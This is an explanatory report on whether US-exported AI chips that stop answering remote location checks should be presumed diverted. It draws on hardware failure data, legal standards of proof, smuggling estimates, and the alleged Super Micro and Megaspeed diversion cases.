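# Whether an AI Chip That Stops Reporting Should Be Presumed Diverted

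## Chips that stop checking in, and the choice of a default presumption

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, and has widened them in stages since October 2022. Smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. One remedy would be to have each exported chip periodically confirm its location over the internet. Congress was considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, which was still under negotiation in November 2026 (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

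A chip may fail to answer a location check because it has been smuggled, or because it has burned out, lost its network connection or been put in storage. Any rule that relies on these checks needs a default assumption about chips that do not answer, and that assumption largely determines who must find out what happened.

### What the controls forbid

An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send a covered chip to a restricted destination or customer, and BIS may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the rules in force since 19 November 2026, under which exporters need a licence for countries in three of BIS's country groups. One of these, Group D:5, covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. BIS's *Addressing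 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The restrictions also cover any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, so its supplier needs a licence even if the company takes delivery in, say, Dubai. The November rule added a control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, wherever the data centres are.

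These restrictions still allow some exports. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the agency reviews licence applications for certain chips. In the text filed with the Federal Register, one licence condition caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what US customers receive.

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. A reseller who receives servers in Malaysia under a licence diverts them by sending them on to Shenzhen, or by selling them to an unlicensed Chinese-owned firm across the street. No location check will reveal the local sale, because the chips hardly move.

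### Why BIS loses sight of a chip

Most American-designed AI chips sold abroad never pass through the United States, because factories elsewhere make them. The designer often does not know who the final customer is. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip's usual route to its user may include a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, there are only a few large distributors, but below them small resellers are scattered across many countries.

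BIS's records do not track the chip down that chain. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, but not how many are in the racks today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres in a special pre-approval programme must keep them and report twice a year. A foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable under US law, but proving the violation may require company records that BIS cannot get without another government's help.

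Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has publicly claimed that it cannot track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). In the same article, Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting". The agency relies instead on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, confessions by companies and a limited number of overseas inspections.

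### One check-in, step by step

The standard proposal comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. Covering the world would probably take several dozen servers at most, with more of them near restricted countries.

A check begins when a landmark server sends the chip a challenge, in effect a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply is useless. Meanwhile the landmark server times the exchange. Half of the round trip gives an estimate of the one-way delay, and the delay sets a limit on distance, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a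 millisecond:

D = 200 × T

Here T is the one-way delay in milliseconds, and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres between the chip and the landmark server, assuming the signal travelled no faster than it would through fibre. The chip may be much nearer than D.

IAPS worked through two cases with real network timings, assuming the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo. The one-way delay is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, a circle that does not reach China. (The circle does touch North Korea, which IAPS discounts because a signal from there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.) In the second, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The delay is 24.24 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka,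 a circle that covers most of China and all of Japan.

The Shanghai timing leaves open the possibility that the chip is in China but does not prove it, because a lawful chip on a slow route can produce the same result as a smuggled one. Shanghai is less than 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, a distance that light in fibre could cover in about 7 milliseconds. Indirect routes, congestion and network equipment account for the rest of the measured time. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

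A stricter version uses the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which rules out cheating by radio or laser link. At that speed, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 kilometres and includes part of China. IAPS expected that a rule this strict would often fail to clear properly located chips, perhaps more than half the time.

Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype of the technique on Nvidia's H100 chip and say that Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips.

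### Three results, and two kinds of silence

A check can end in three ways. First, a properly signed reply may arrive fast enough to exclude every restricted country, which confirms that the chip is in place. With a register of where each chip belongs, regulators could also require the reply to be consistent with the registered site. Second, the signed reply may arrive too slowly, as it would from Shanghai, or contradict the register, in which case the chip is not confirmed in place. For example, a chip registered in Brazil cannot be there if its reply reaches Osaka in 5 milliseconds. Third, there may be no reply. For practical purposes, a reply without a valid signature counts as no reply.

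Fist's account of the benefits in Reuters sorted chips into only two groups, those that very probably have not been smuggled and those that "warrant further investigation". That is a reasonable way to decide which chips to inspect, but it puts slow replies and missing replies together, and they are different evidence. A slow reply at least shows that the chip works, that somebody has connected it, and that it is within some very large circle, while a missing reply shows none of this. IAPS lists blocking and falsifying as the two ways to attack a location check. Faking a convincing location takes engineering, but blocking the check may take no more than a firewall setting. If smugglers faced penalties for a bad result and none for a missing one, they would have a clear reason to block the check.

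IAPS lists chips that have never reported a location separately from chips that reported for a while and then stopped.

A chip that has never reported may still be in its box. It cannot answer a check without electricity, a server, working software and a network connection, and it has none of these in a shipping crate or warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a basic limit of the method, since it also means that nobody would detect a diversion in transit. Even a legitimate shipment will normally be silent for weeks or months after export, so silence does not distinguish it from a stolen one. A rule about such chips needs a deadline for the first check-in, or the owner could always say that installation was delayed.

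When a chip stops reporting, the investigator knows where and when it was last confirmed and which operator had it running. Something has changed since then, but the cause may be innocent. Lawful chips also go silent because of hardware faults, network outages or retirement, and a working chip put back in storage as a spare cannot report either. The investigator can still focus on what happened at one data centre after one date, whereas tracing a chip that never reported has to start with the shipping papers.

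In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS asks the exporter or user to start the check, so a working chip may also fail to report because someone ignored the request.

### Presumptions, burdens and standards of proof

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once somebody has shown another. For example, courts in common-law countries generally presume that a missing person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. Like most presumptions, this one is rebuttable, so evidence that the person is alive defeats it. A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted, which makes it in effect a rule of law.

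Suppose a company in Penang holds a licence for 1,000 chips, eight of them stopped reporting in March, and BIS wants to fine the company for diverting those eight. The burden of proof covers two duties. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to put forward enough evidence on a point, such as whether the chips were diverted, for it to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

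With no presumption, BIS has both the burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion. If its only evidence is the chips' silence, and silence alone could not reasonably support a finding of diversion, the company wins without having to respond. With a presumption of diversion, the company loses unless it produces evidence of its own, such as repair records or the dead boards themselves. Under the lighter kind of presumption, which Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes the default in federal civil trials, BIS must still persuade the decision-maker that the chips were diverted. Under the heavier kind, the company must persuade the decision-maker that they were not, and BIS wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

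The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true. Certain serious civil matters require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the claim is highly probable. Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Reasonable suspicion and probable cause are lower standards than any of these, and can justify a stop or a search but not a punishment. If the silence of the Penang chips made diversion 30 per cent likely, that could justify sending an inspector, but it would not support a fine under the preponderance standard.

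BIS already presumes that certain advanced chips are of the restricted data-centre type unless the factory or packaging firm that handles them can show otherwise by an approved route, and the November rule narrowed those routes. A presumption about chips that stop reporting would require the owner to show where a chip has gone, which may be harder than proving what type it is.

### Four possible defaults

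The most lenient default presumes nothing from a missed check-in. BIS would record it and do nothing unless other evidence, such as a tip or a customs record, pointed to diversion. Owners would have no paperwork, and no honest company would be penalized for a broken cable. But the checks would in effect be voluntary, since anyone hiding a diverted chip could ignore them.

A rule could instead require the owner of a silent chip to explain what happened and offer some support for the explanation. An owner who failed to do so would face an inspection, with a penalty only if the inspection found a violation. Avellar and Grunewald favour something similar for anomalies in general, with remote checks first, then video or on-site inspection, then enforcement if investigators confirm a breach. They also propose that BIS name a chip by serial number and give its holder a short deadline, perhaps 24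 to 48 hours, to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This would suit silent chips well, because an owner can still ship a burned-out chip that cannot respond to a landmark server.

This default requires inspectors, and BIS has few for the number of chips abroad. It also requires knowing whom to ask about a chip that stops reporting. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip changes owner. Without a record of this kind, the request for an explanation may go to a reseller who sold the chip two years ago.

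Under a stronger rule, BIS would presume that a chip that stopped reporting had been diverted unless its owner restored contact or accounted for it within a grace period, perhaps 30 days. An owner who did neither would face a fine or the loss of future licences, and BIS would no longer have to find the chip in China to impose the penalty. The rule's effect would depend largely on the length of the grace period and on whether the owner had only to produce evidence against diversion or also had to prove that the chip was not diverted. The rule would most obviously hurt honest but careless companies that scrapped a dead chip and kept no record.

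The harshest default penalises the owner or disables the chip automatically, without any finding that the chip was diverted. IAPS describes "region locking", which shuts a chip down if its location cannot be confirmed, and a milder form that slows the chip's connections to other chips until the owner clarifies the situation. Representative Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat whose plans Reuters reported, wanted to stop chips without a proper licence from starting up. A chip that is cut off from the network cannot receive an order to switch off, so it would have to track the time since its last successful check and shut itself down. IAPS notes that this could require a reliable clock on the chip. A long outage at a lawful data centre would then turn off every chip in the building. Automatic fines avoid that problem, but they only reach owners BIS can find, and the paper owner of a smuggled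 chip may be a shell company.

The sensible default depends on how often lawful chips and diverted chips each stop reporting. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a failure to report raises the probability that a chip was diverted only if diverted chips are more likely than lawful ones to stop reporting.

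## Reliability records: how often lawful chips fall silent

Most public evidence on how often AI chips fail comes from companies trying to keep training runs going. Training a large model uses thousands of chips working together, and one failure can stop them all, so operators log what broke and how long the repair took. Nearly all the chips in these logs are GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common kind of AI chip.

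In the logs, lawful chips often drop out and usually return within hours. Permanent breakdowns are much rarer. In the study that export-control researchers cite, about 0.45 per cent of GPUs needed replacing each year. Retirement probably takes far more chips out of use than breakdowns do, but there is little data on it.

### Faults in the chip or server

A chip can lose contact with the server it sits in, a fault engineers call falling off the bus. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied seven such cases on three machines at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, and had complete records for five. The chips' temperature and power readings often looked normal up to the failure, and then some or all of them disappeared. To a remote observer, a chip that someone had removed would look much the same. Staff on site have more information, because a health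 check lists the GPUs in each machine every 30 minutes. If it finds a problem, the scheduling software takes the machine out of service and logs the change.

Often a silent chip is fine and something else in the server has broken. A machine in Google's data centres has more than 100 replaceable parts, according to Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) in *HardwareDx*, and when one fails, the whole machine stops working, commonly with eight GPUs inside. Monitoring software then takes the machine offline and runs stress tests that last many hours. A technician reseats or replaces the suspect part and the tests start again, until the machine passes. Stubborn cases go to specialists. Google stores each failed test and repair in sequence, and a record like that would explain a silent chip, but a small data centre may have only an email to the vendor.

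*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui et al., 2025) measured how long such faults last on Delta, a system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with 448 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs and 608 of the newer H100s. The logs cover 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, or 11.7 million GPU-hours, and record 16,642 critical errors. Failed machines returned to service after an average of 0.88 hours if they held A100s and 2.2 hours if they held H100s. One H100 machine needed only a two-minute reboot, while an A100 machine was out for 23 hours, including the wait for other users' jobs to finish before the restart.

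Cui and colleagues estimated from these figures that an A100 machine was available 99.4 per cent of the time and an H100 machine 99.3 per cent. A location check at a random moment would therefore have found roughly 0.6 per cent of the A100 machines and 0.7 per cent of the H100 machines out of service. These shares may be too high, because the estimate assumes that every critical error took a machine down, and a machine waiting to restart is still switched on and could perhaps answer. But the estimate also leaves out power cuts and network failures, which would raise them. In either case, a second check a day or two later would have reached most of the missing machines.

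### Power cuts, broken links and blocked traffic

A power cut silences every chip on the site at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one AI model was built and run, describes several power events that made the developers' entire GPU fleet unusable. Single machines also crashed and became unreachable without warning, mostly because of power faults, which the hosting provider fixed promptly. Outages like these are easy to corroborate because the provider, the electricity company and other customers in the building keep their own records. A smuggler could still use a real outage as cover, so chips that stay silent after others at the site resume reporting warrant questions.

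A given network link or switch rarely fails. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their rack switches failed in an average month, and 0.051 per cent of the switches had a critical error or crashed. A failed rack switch can cut off every server in the rack. Alibaba avoids this by connecting each server to two switches, but cheaper installations may not. The failure figures cover only equipment inside the data centre, and a check-in must also cross the public internet. A cut cable outside the building could stop a whole site from reporting until the network operator repaired it, and the operator's fault report would show the time of the repair.

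A firewall change can have the same effect without any hardware failing. An administrator tightens the rules on outgoing traffic, perhaps after a security audit, and the firewall blocks the chip's signed replies. The chip keeps working, so people on site have little reason to notice, and the silence lasts until somebody asks about it. A well-run network has a dated log of such changes, which can show that a rule changed on 4 March but not whether the administrator meant to block the location check.

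Some networks never connect to the internet. Banks, hospitals and defence contractors may keep sensitive systems offline, and a chip installed in one might never report. The owner would know this before buying the chip and could tell BIS when applying for the licence, so an offline cluster is a poor excuse if the owner first mentions it after a missed check-in.

### Software faults, including the verifier's own

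A location check depends on working software at both ends and often on a certificate, a digital document that authenticates the key the chip uses to sign its replies. Many certificates expire, after which a strict verifier will reject even a valid signature. The problem lasts until somebody renews the certificate, and it is among the simplest to confirm, because the certificate contains its expiry date. It could also affect thousands of chips on the same day if a manufacturer issued their certificates together.

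Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, takes longer to fix. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card that Meta designed for its own general-purpose servers. Meta's standard maintenance system takes at least about 60 days to install new firmware on just over 90 per cent of the fleet. It could not reach 5 to 10 per cent of the machines because it updates neighbouring machines together, and a machine in repair blocked the update for the others in its group. Meta eventually built a second system to reach them. AI chips might be easier or harder to update than these cards. But if a location check stopped accepting old firmware after two months, even a company with Meta's resources could have lawful chips that failed it. Serious firmware faults can last longer. Meta had about 14 in six years with network cards from outside vendors, and they took a median of 20 weeks to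 resolve.

The same account describes a failure caused by monitoring. Meta changed the settings of a service that checks the health of its machines, and the service began sending larger packets of data. A bug in the new cards' startup software allowed one oversized packet to block everything behind it. About 3 per cent of the cards then failed to start their machines over the network. Engineers opened hundreds of repair tickets and took three weeks to find the cause. During that time, some working machines also sat idle because they shared a tray with failed ones. A location check is also a message that an outside system sends to a very large number of machines, so a badly tested change by the verifier could do similar damage. The owners would have no record of the cause, because the mistake would be in the verifier's change log.

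The verifier's servers can go down too. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region left a main database service without a working internet address. Other Amazon services in the region began to fail, as did websites and apps around the world that relied on them, and Amazon took about 15 hours to return the region to normal. If a chip company had kept its register or its landmark servers' software there, compliant chips on several continents could have appeared to stop reporting at the same time, even though none had moved.

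### What the large training runs counted

The best-known failure counts come from Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of the stops were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of those 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If each unexpected stop had meant one dead chip, Meta would have been losing chips at a rate of about 17 per cent a year.

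It was losing far fewer than that, because most stops do not break a chip. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a way to resume training on the same hardware, cites two earlier counts in which a simple restart fixed 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73 per cent in a study of 256 GPUs. The two shares differ too much for either to be much use as a general rule. In all the failures that a restart fixed, though, the chips were usable again without a reset or a repair, and could probably have answered a location check within minutes of the failure.

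A more recent count from Meta gives the causes in detail. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report on a recurring job that used about 32,000 GPUs and suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The Llama 3 figures work out at about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs to a server. Of the 678 interruptions in the newer count, 155 came from causes that would clearly take a machine off the network for a time:

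| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Maintenance on the server | 42 |
| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 |
| Reboots | 38 |
| Network switches and cables | 36 |

That is 23 per cent of the total. Another 122 interruptions involved devices on the server's internal connections, including some GPUs, and if all of those had stopped a chip from reporting, the share would be 41 per cent. The most common single cause was faulty GPU memory, but a chip with that fault can often still report, at least until a technician removes the server for repair.

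A smaller South Korean study, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, a newer model than the H100, which were training a language model in late 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. In two, a whole machine became unreachable, and in two more a GPU lost its connection to its server, so 4 of the 17 would probably have caused a missed check-in. Five others were faults in the connections between GPUs, which would not necessarily have stopped a chip from answering. The cluster also kept its training, storage and management traffic on separate networks, so a check-in sent over the management network could have got through while the training network was down.

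Published recovery times can mislead in the opposite direction. Lablup's automatic system resumed training after a median of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours by hand. But for more serious faults, the system moves the job to a spare machine, and the faulty one may stay off for much longer. Just 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators withdrew a machine from training, though some withdrawn machines were merely slow and would have answered a check. Similarly, all seven lost-chip incidents in Göttingen happened on three machines. An investigator should therefore look at a chip's history, because a server that has dropped out and come back four times since January has probably just failed again.

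### Chips that never come back

To measure permanent failures, researchers have to count the chips that operators replaced. Cui and colleagues recorded only six in the whole Delta study. Four A100s would no longer start, and two H100s had memory errors that the chips' built-in repair mechanism could not fix. Six replacements in 11.7 million GPU-hours is about 0.45 per cent a year. Avellar and Grunewald cite this rate, which they express as roughly nine chips a year in a fleet of 2,000, to show that data centres are already used to removing chips.

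Six replacements are few to base a rule on, and the true rate for the whole fleet could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. The A100s needed replacing at about 0.36 per cent a year and the H100s at about 0.82 per cent, but the H100 figure is based on two chips in less than five months. Delta is also a single publicly funded system with full-time engineers, and chips in a hot, badly maintained building might not last as long.

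*ReviveMoE* (2026) gives a far higher figure, citing a report from IBM of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Over a year that comes to between 24 and 60 failures per 100 units, although *ReviveMoE* does not specify whether the units are chips or whole servers. Most of the difference from Delta is probably one of definition, since a failed power supply or cable is a hardware failure but does not require replacing a GPU. The IBM figure may be more relevant to a location check, because a server waiting two weeks for the vendor's engineer is silent whichever part broke.

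Some older hardware has failed far more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* converts to a failure rate of about 0.3 a year, more than 60 times Delta's replacement rate. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. Titan's rate should not be applied to an H100, but it shows that a presumption based on a low failure rate could be badly wrong for a defective generation of chips.

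A broken chip at least leaves evidence. The owner has the dead board or the paperwork from returning it to the manufacturer, and the serial number on either should match the chip that stopped reporting.

Spares are harder to count because operators keep them in different ways. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare machines out of 63, and Cui and colleagues calculated that a month-long job on 608 H100s would need about 5 per cent extra capacity to keep running through failures. A spare left powered on in the rack can respond to a check like any other chip, but one stored in a cupboard cannot, and it may stay there for a year. In principle a stored spare is easy to verify, since someone can show it to an inspector or plug it in. Its record is an entry in the operator's inventory, if the operator keeps one.

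Retirement is probably the largest cause of permanent silence. Titan ran for nearly seven years. If a company kept all its chips that long and replaced them evenly, it would retire about 14 per cent of them a year, about 30 times the rate at which Delta replaced broken ones. In practice, retirements come in batches. When Oak Ridge shut Titan down, thousands of GPUs stopped working together, and all of them would have stopped answering a location check. An owner who scraps chips can usually get a certificate from the recycler. An owner who sells them has an invoice, but the sale is innocent only if export rules allow the buyer to have the chips. Even a permitted buyer may leave them in a warehouse for months or never set up the location check, and the seller may then be unable to explain the silence even though everyone has obeyed the law.

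Even careful operators do not always record why a device left service. The cloud-storage company Backblaze has published data on its hard drives since 2013, but *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) had to infer why drives were removed. For instance, when many drives of one model disappeared from the data on the same day, it treated them as a planned withdrawal. Some drives that Backblaze had marked as failed later reappeared in the data, and the analysis could not explain why. Chip owners would have more reason to keep good records, because hard drives are cheap and no regulator asks where they went. Owners would need to start before the chips stop reporting, because it is hard to work out what happened to one board three years later.

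### The missing figure

These studies count errors, interrupted jobs, machines out of service and parts replaced, but not missed check-ins. A software bug can stop a job on 32,000 chips while every chip is still able to report. If a firewall change blocks reports from all 32,000, the job can continue uninterrupted, so the change would never appear in a failure log. Avellar and Grunewald do not give a rate of missed replies either.

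The measured rate of silence among lawful chips would depend on how the check worked. A system that tried once a month and recorded any failure would count many machines that were only rebooting. One that kept trying for two weeks before recording a failure would exclude nearly all of those, leaving mostly chips that were under long repair, stored as spares, on blocked or offline networks, or retired. This is one reason the length of the grace period matters.

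The studies also come mainly from research centres or large, expert operators such as Meta, Google and ByteDance. The export rules are aimed at least as much at resellers and mid-sized data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Their chips might break no more often, but repairs could take longer and records could be worse. A trial could measure these differences directly by running the location check for a year, without penalties, on a few thousand chips at sites that inspectors visit, and recording how long each silence lasts and what caused it.

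## Smuggling cases: how many chips are diverted, and what they do afterwards

How much BIS should worry when a chip stops reporting depends partly on how many chips smugglers divert and partly on whether diverted chips would stop reporting. Researchers have published several estimates of the number diverted. The evidence on the second question is indirect, because most of the chips in the known cases were never required to report their location.

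### Estimates of the number smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, using ranges based on press reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but they call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

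A later estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, covers smuggling up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input. It estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and once from evidence of chips on sale in China.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the chips publicly alleged to be diverted or missing, which came to about 157,000. It lowered the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second, it adapted Grunewald and Fist's sellers-times-sales method. It assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips went through dealers a journalist could find, and scaled up its estimate to include the rest.

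The results are in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. The median was about 530,000 from the diversion evidence and 700,000 from the resale evidence. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The number of physical chips is smaller, because a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100. A location check deals with chips one at a time, so the chip counts matter more:

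| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

The two figures for 2024 are close, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from Grunewald and Fist, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

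As a separate check, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, another Epoch AI analysis. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is enough to buy about 100,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by the largest case on Epoch AI's list. Smuggled servers can appear in Chinese customs records because selling these chips is legal in China, so the importer has much less reason than the exporter to hide them. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips.

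### From a total to a share

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. Many of those chips never left the United States, so the share of exports that smugglers diverted must be higher. There seems to be no published count of exports over the same period. If between a quarter and a half of the world total was outside the United States, smuggled chips would make up about 6 to 12 per cent of that part at the median, and 3 to 29 per cent across Epoch AI's range. These figures are probably slightly too low, because the world total includes Chinese-made chips and chips that China bought legally.

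An average like this can be badly wrong for a particular buyer. Suppose ten companies each buy 1,000 chips, and one is a front that sends 900 to China. The overall share is 9 per cent, but it is 90 per cent for the front company and zero for the other nine. The prior probability that a chip was diverted, before considering that it has stopped reporting, should therefore reflect who bought it and where it was shipped.

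The trade figures do not suggest that most chips sent to Malaysia leave for China, despite the country's poor reputation as a smuggling route. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, Malaysia imported $1.12 billion of GPUs in January 2025 and $2.74 billion in April. Imports in those two months alone exceed the two-year discrepancy of $3.2 billion. If imports averaged $1 billion a month over the two years, the discrepancy would be about 13 per cent of the total. This comparison would miss any chips smuggled through other countries.

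The diverted share varies far more between buyers. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad has probably diverted almost nothing. At the other extreme, prosecutors say one buyer ordered servers mainly to supply China.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers containing Nvidia chips as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped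 them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not give a total for how much of that reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and most of them went to China.

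Super Micro's compliance staff noticed that the orders were growing, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers. Prosecutors say that Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

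For an audit in August 2025, the defendants also allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in a rented warehouse. The real servers had already gone to China. When the Commerce Department sent an officer to do its own inspection in December, the defendants allegedly used some of the same dummies again. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies beforehand. The two used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then packed the dummies in Super Micro's packaging.

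*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. They have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive says the defendants deceived the company too.

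A dummy server can pass a visual inspection if it has the right shape, box and serial number sticker, but it contains no working chip that could sign a challenge. If the inspector had picked ten servers at random and asked Company-1 to plug each one in and run a location check, any dummy among them would have failed.

A remote check without an inspection might have been less effective. Company-1 could have said the chips weren't reporting because the servers were in storage, unless BIS had set a deadline for the first check-in or become suspicious of a company that kept buying servers and never switched any on.

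The case also weakens some of the evidence that honest owners would naturally offer. A photograph of a serial-number sticker proves little if somebody can move the sticker with a hair dryer. An owner with a chip in storage can power it up instead. A burned-out chip can't be powered up, so BIS might need the manufacturer to examine the board itself.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves roughly 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for.

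Breakdowns cannot explain a gap that size, since a fleet of 136,000 chips would lose about 600 a year at the replacement rate in the Delta study. Many more of the missing chips could be in storage, in transit or waiting for a data centre to open, especially at a company that was buying so fast. The import total and the catalogue may also refer to different dates. Epoch AI allowed that Megaspeed might have diverted none of the missing chips, whereas it assumed that at least half of the Super Micro servers had gone to China.

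Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online. But *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Megaspeed had been under investigation since 2024, that Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed has announced an internal inquiry by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, over suspected diversion to China. The listing is an agency's finding about risk and does not establish where the 50,000 chips are.

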